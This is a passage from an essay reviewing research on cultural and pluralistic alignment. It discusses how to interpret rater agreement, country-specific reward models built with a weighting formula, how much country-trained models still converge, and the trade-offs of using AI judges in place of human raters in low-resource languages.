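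That figure is less striking than it sounds, because participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same standard. The figure shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable, but not that the answers reflect different cultural viewpoints. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three raters accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

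If raters must pick a single winner, the data cannot distinguish an answer they liked slightly less from one they found unacceptable. This is Chua and colleagues' stronger point. They did not test whether one ethnic group outvotes another, and they trained no reward model. A reward model would not necessarily discard the second-best answer, because it scores every answer.

### Reward models for particular groups

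If one model cannot satisfy everyone, developers could train a separate reward model for each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) tests this approach with PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

Their method begins with a general reward model, which stands in for mainstream preferences. To build a Chilean version, they discard the comparisons on which the general model already agrees with the Chilean rater, because these reveal little that is specific to Chile. They then give each remaining comparison a weight:

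weight = min(1, exp((r_chosen − r_rejected) / β))

Here r is the general model's score, and β sets how quickly the weight falls. With β at 1, a comparison counts for 37% of its normal value if the general model scored the rejected answer one point higher than the chosen one, and 5% if the gap was three points. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement is more likely to be a real cultural difference, while a large one may be a mistake or an extreme view.

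The gains were modest. A general reward model from OpenAssistant correctly predicted 58.6% of participants' choices, averaged over the seven countries. Ordinary fine-tuning on each country's ratings raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4%. Mexico had the largest improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, at nearly 7 points. With Tülu 3, a larger and more recent reward model, ordinary fine-tuning scored 62.9% and the best version of the method 63.0%. Guessing would get half of the choices right, so these models still leave much of people's preferences unexplained.

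The method looked better on an international opinion survey, where the average match with national opinion rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. But that average covers only four countries, all chosen because the method had already worked well there, and the score for Australia fell slightly.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that English ratings may not represent what Chileans or Mexicans would prefer in Spanish, and that treating a country as one group can hide its minorities. They also warn that others could use such models for propaganda aimed at particular regions. The weighting also gives the least influence to the views furthest from the mainstream. These may include some of a group's most firmly held views, which the formula cannot distinguish from errors.

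Training for a particular country may also have less effect than intended. Agarwal and colleagues found that the five country models trained on PLURAL moved closer to their targets but stayed very similar to one another, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' actual profiles. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers raised this to 30%, which suggests that the training method, and not just the data, causes some of the loss.

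### AI judges in place of raters

Better ways of combining people's preferences matter little if developers don't ask people for them. AI judges now do much of the comparing, as they did for Aya, and some companies also write the principles that a judge applies, an approach known as constitutional AI. The objection is that this returns decisions to developers, who choose the judge, write its instructions and decide when its verdicts are good enough, while speakers of the language may have no say. Agreement between models is also a poor substitute for speakers' approval. Cohere's reward model and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on 87.3% of rankings across Aya's 23 languages, but they could be making the same mistakes.

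People outside companies can also write principles. PRISM's participants wrote their own, and many asked for factual accuracy, professionalism and harmlessness. But someone would still have to reconcile 1,500 sets of instructions, so the problem of pooling remains.

The main defence of AI judges is that good preference data is "virtually non-existent in many languages", as Dang and colleagues put it, and that human annotation is slow and expensive. The cost argument is not very convincing for widely spoken languages. PRISM paid £9 an hour for tasks that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 in wages for the whole dataset. Meta paid $28 to $90 an hour for Community Alignment, but a large company can afford that.

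Coverage is a harder problem, especially for low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data. Agarwal and colleagues could not find enough people on Prolific to evaluate their models even in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Masakhane's network can reach speakers whom such platforms miss, but its largest set of translation ratings relied on only two people per language. Collecting tens of thousands of comparisons in each of these languages would take far more raters than any of these projects has found.

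AI judges are hard to avoid in such languages, but they are probably also least reliable there, because they were trained on less text. Measuring their reliability requires some of the speakers they are meant to replace, though fewer than building a full dataset would. The check by Aakanksha and colleagues suggests that this is worth doing, since a small sample was enough to reveal how much harm GPT-4 had missed.
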